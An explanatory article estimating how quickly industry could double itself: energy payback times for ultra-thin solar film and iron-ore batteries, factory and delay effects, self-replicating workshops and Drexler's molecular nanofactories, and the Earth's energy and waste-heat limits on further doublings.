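The figures for today include heat lost in power stations, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of effort have barely changed that ratio. Copper has a negative minimum because its usual ores contain sulphur, which releases energy when it reacts with oxygen. But miners have to crush some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and that takes far more energy than the chemistry.

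This is a minimum amount of energy and doesn't set a minimum time. A plant that needs half as much material per watt generates the energy used to build it in half the time, so most of the speed in Binder's analysis comes from making things thinner.

### A power plant that lasts one year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Durability matters little in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designed a system to last one year. Its panels are a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. Two thin layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light strongly, generate the power.

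A square metre of solar film takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. It converts a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, it takes 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

A solar power system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. The panels account for only 1.8 of those days, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and transmission line for 6.6. Making every material with the least energy thermodynamics allows would cut the total to 3.4 days.

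Batteries take a lot of energy to make because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of material can store, and making the material means forming or breaking the same kinds of bonds. Binder proposes storing power in iron ore, which costs almost nothing. The battery turns the ore into metallic iron by day and lets it rust at night. This wastes nearly half the electricity but still shortens the payback time over long distances, because a line without batteries has to carry the noon peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

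### Adding factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week, ignoring the energy needed to build the factories that make it. In a fast-growing economy, those factories have had little time to make up for that energy. If capital grows at rate g, its average age is 1/g, so at 10% a day the average factory is ten days old.

Binder handles this by giving each production step a breakeven time, after which as much energy has passed through the plant as it took to build. An aluminium smelting cell breaks even after 16 days. Energy costs at that step then rise by a factor of 1 + 16g. Adding up all the steps gives

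g·(10.4 + 154g) = 1,

with g per day. The 154 comes from multiplying each step's share of the payback time by its breakeven time. The solution is g = 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days.

Delays add to this because energy spent τ days before a plant starts working counts e^(gτ) times as much. If a factory takes three weeks to build and the system doubles every 16 days, the energy that goes into the factory costs about 1.6 times as much as it would without the wait. Binder's results for four designs are:

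| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These are all the shortest possible times. In the first row, the panels and wiring generate the energy used to make them in under two days, but the factories and delays lengthen the doubling time to nine days. If transport takes up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month, depending on the design. Using factories as heavy as today's would lengthen the 13-day doubling time to 32 days.

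Some production steps would stay slow even with perfect scheduling. Refining copper and nickel with electricity takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in needles instead of smooth plates. A steel billet needs 18 hours to cool enough to handle, and porcelain needs a day in the kiln. New furnaces must warm up over one or two weeks to keep their linings from cracking. A solar field finished at sunset produces no power until sunrise.

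The longest of these delays, the week-long wait for electrorefined metals, hardly affects the result because those metals account for only about 4% of the energy invested in the system. Engineers could also replace electrorefining with another process. About two thirds of the energy is invested one or two days before the system first produces power. That interval depends largely on the wait for sunrise, which engineers cannot shorten because the Earth's rotation sets it.

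### What nobody has demonstrated

No company has built such a system or its factories. Perovskite cells with two light-absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers do not yet make them at scale. Binder's design needs whole panels that are about 25% efficient and last a year outdoors. Researchers have tested the catalyst in his battery for hundreds of hours, which is far less than a year. The design does not depend on this catalyst, because a simpler one would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

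The estimates for factories are more doubtful. Binder had an AI model, Claude, design the lightest workable plant for each of 36 processes and estimate how long it would take to build. The estimates were usually two to three weeks, but even Tesla's Shanghai factory took at least eight times as long. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers seriously, though the energy used is spread over so many components that an error in one would not much change the time needed to recover that energy.

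The calculation also covers only the energy system. Binder thinks that vehicles, robots and chips could be harder to speed up because they need longer supply chains. An advanced processor, for example, now spends at least three months in the factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, the chips going into new robots would have been started when the economy was about one fiftieth the size. To keep up, chip-making would have to become much faster, switch to simpler chips or take up a far larger share of production. Sixteen days is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast energy would allow an economy to grow, but other parts of production could make actual growth slower.

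### Why smaller machines work faster

Making machines smaller could shorten delays throughout industry. If every dimension of a machine tool shrinks by a factor of N and its parts move at the same speed, each part has 1/N as far to go, so a cycle takes 1/N of the time. The acceleration is N times as high, but the parts are 1/N as long, so the stress in them stays the same.

Each small machine makes objects that weigh 1/N³ as much, but makes them N times as often. Since the machine also weighs 1/N³ as much, each kilogram of machinery makes N times as much product per hour. A thousand small machines can therefore outproduce one large machine of the same total weight, if they can do the same work.

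In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) estimates how quickly a metal workshop in a one-metre box could copy itself. He starts from the year or so that a machinist would need to build a copy of an ordinary machine shop. Making the tools one fifth of the usual size would divide that time by five, working around the clock would divide it by four, and a robot's clumsiness would double it, giving about five weeks. Feynman suggests making most of the copies at the smallest size and only then building larger machines.

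But his workshop takes in steel castings, electronics and other ready-made parts, so the five weeks leave out the time needed to make those parts from raw materials. He also replaces some modern materials with steel to keep the machine simple. Readers objected that manufacturers use plastic parts and carbide cutting tools because they save money and time, so a simpler workshop might be less productive.

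Several processes do not speed up in proportion to 1/N. Electric motors have to be larger relative to the rest of a small machine. A steelworks needs a large mass of molten metal, because a small mass has more surface relative to its volume and cools too quickly. Feynman guesses that the minimum is about a cubic metre, enough for a hundred of his workshops. Chemical reactions run no faster in a small vessel, unless mixing or heating was slowing them down.

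Friction becomes a bigger problem as machines shrink. A machine N times smaller has N times as much rubbing surface for its weight, so it produces N times as much frictional heat per kilogram at the same speed. One tiny machine loses this heat easily because its outer surface is large for its weight, but a kilogram of them packed together has no more outer surface than a kilogram of anything else, so it needs cooling channels throughout. Wear also matters more because small parts have less material to lose. Physics World's *Friction at the nano-scale* notes that shearing off a single layer of atoms can destroy a nanomachine.

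### Drexler's molecular factories

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular-scale machines that build products by placing molecules one at a time. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) quotes the book's estimates of more than a million operations per second for each device, and under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) to make a kilogram of products or to double productive capital. Drexler's design for a molecular arm has about four million atoms. If the arm placed one atom per operation, at a million operations per second, it would place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds.

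A whole factory would be slower than an arm because it also has to assemble large products. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a one-kilogram system, outlined by Drexler, with ten stages in which small machines make parts for larger ones. It would produce about a kilogram an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

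In a related design by Merkle, larger systems still take longer to copy themselves. Each cubical unit receives parts from four cubes half as wide, which run twice as fast. Adding a larger stage multiplies the system's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the system takes twice as long to make its own mass. Freitas and Merkle explain that replication time therefore grows with the cube root of mass, so a factory 1,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to copy itself.

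Freitas and Merkle found that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass across 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines. Their formula gives about seven months for a mass of one kilogram and under an hour for the mass of a bacterium. Most of the machines exist only as designs, and the pattern does not show that a machine light enough to copy itself quickly under the formula would work. One real robot, made of LEGO, copied itself much faster than the formula predicts for its mass because it only had to join a few ready-made parts.

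Hourly copying also requires a lot of energy. Freitas and Merkle give a range from about 100,000 joules per kilogram for nearly reversible assembly to 100 million for chemical methods. The lower figure can only cover assembly from chemicals that already contain most of the energy, since even making polyethylene takes at least 17.5 million joules per kilogram. At the higher figure, a one-kilogram factory making its own mass every hour would use 28 kilowatts. Supplying that would take about 700 square metres of Binder's solar film. That much film weighs 70 kilograms, so the factory would need almost three days to make it.

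This agrees with Binder's own view. He finds that nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it had to store power and send it over long distances. If it did everything locally, he cannot rule out doubling times of several days. A factory could double hourly for a while if it drew on a large power grid it didn't have to build.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a doubling time of days or weeks for the nanotechnology stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. They exclude bacteria as too simple to rebuild a modern economy and look at animals with brains instead. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This comparison favors machines, because animals eat food that other organisms have already made, while industry has to start from rock. Plants are a fairer comparison. Duckweed can double in under two days using sunlight, air and dissolved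 minerals, though it does not have to smelt anything.

The physicist Jeremy England calculated that *E. coli* bacteria give off at most about six times the minimum heat needed to copy themselves, and concluded that bacteria could in principle divide much faster (Trafton, 2013, *Physicist finds that E. coli replicate close to thermodynamic limits of efficiency*). Their molecular machinery, rather than thermodynamics, limits their speed, and the same may be true of artificial machines.

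### Would molecular machines work?

The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines that build things atom by atom would not work. He said atoms would stick to the tool meant to release them, and the roughly ten tool atoms needed to control a reaction would not all fit in the available space. Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms and that about three atoms at the working site would be enough. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won this debate, citing a Japanese team that in 2003 picked up and replaced silicon atoms at −195 °C. But he adds that very few relevant experiments exist and that nobody has used the method to build a motor. Moving one atom is also weak evidence that the process could run a million times a second inside a machine that has to build another machine.

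The physicist Richard Jones raised different problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. At room temperature, atoms constantly jiggle. Drexler calculated that the tip of a molecular arm could still stay within one atomic diameter of its target. Jones accepted that this precision was necessary but said it might not be enough, because the arm's mounting and the other parts also move. He wanted simulations of whole mechanisms at realistic temperatures. He also warned that surface forces and friction would grow as machines shrank.

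Another worry is that small pieces of diamond, Drexler's preferred material, might change shape, because atoms on the surface of a tiny diamond sphere can rearrange into graphite. In a reply to *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, one reader pointed out that adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond capped with hydrogen, survives melting at 270 °C without turning into graphite. This shows that some diamond-like structures are stable, but a working machine would need moving surfaces that stay stable while they touch.

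Two supporters, Freitas and Merkle, answer the friction argument by citing detailed calculations for individual parts. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that wants to build such machines, keeps a long list of unsolved problems that includes Jones's. Jones said in the Foresight Institute interview *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* that the project would be much harder than many of Drexler's followers think, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Drexler's estimate of hours will remain theoretical until someone builds a molecular machine that makes parts for another. Binder's estimate of weeks is also theoretical, but most of the processes it relies on already exist in some form.

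Even if Drexler is right, miniaturisation cannot make machines infinitely fast. Shrinking them from metres to a tenth of a micrometre would make their mechanical cycles about ten million times faster, but an arm cannot be smaller than the atoms it is made of. Freitas and Merkle note that control errors increase rapidly as devices shrink, so the useful limit is probably above atomic size.

### How many doublings are left on Earth?

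The faster industry grows, the sooner it runs out of room. People now use about 18 terawatts of power. Binder calculates that his solar film would deliver about 6 petawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. That is 333 times current use, or only 8.4 doublings, which would take about four months at two weeks per doubling and a little over eight years at one year per doubling.

The build-up would take longer if it started small. Growing from one gigawatt to 6 petawatts takes 22.5 doublings, or about a year at 16 days each. The practical limit is lower than 6 petawatts, because nobody would cover every farm, forest and city with plastic. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts, and tin at around one petawatt. Engineers could probably design panels without caesium and get iodine from seawater, but they would have to do so within weeks to keep the growth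 going.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots could reach doubling times of under a day before filling the Earth. The energy limit makes that unlikely under their middle assumption, in which the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If future robots used one kilowatt each, 6 petawatts could run six trillion of them, about 20 doublings from today's roughly five million industrial robots. If the doubling time started at a year, it would by then have fallen to about four to six days. Faster learning or smaller robots could lower it further.

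Nuclear fusion could supply more power than sunlight on land, but nearly all the power people use ends up as heat. If people used 2 petawatts from non-solar sources, less than seven doublings from today, the heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Six doublings later, the heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature would rise from 15 °C to roughly 70 °C. Solar power avoids much of this problem because it uses energy that reaches the Earth anyway, though dark panels absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover.

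Moving industry into space would give it more room to grow. Energy use would have to double about 44 times from its present level to match the Sun's whole output, which would take less than two years at two weeks per doubling. But spacecraft need months or years to carry materials between planets, so doubling times that short could hardly last. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. An industry spreading in all directions at nearly that speed could at best reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it started. After 100 years, the next doubling of that volume would take 26 years, and after 1,000 years it would take 260.
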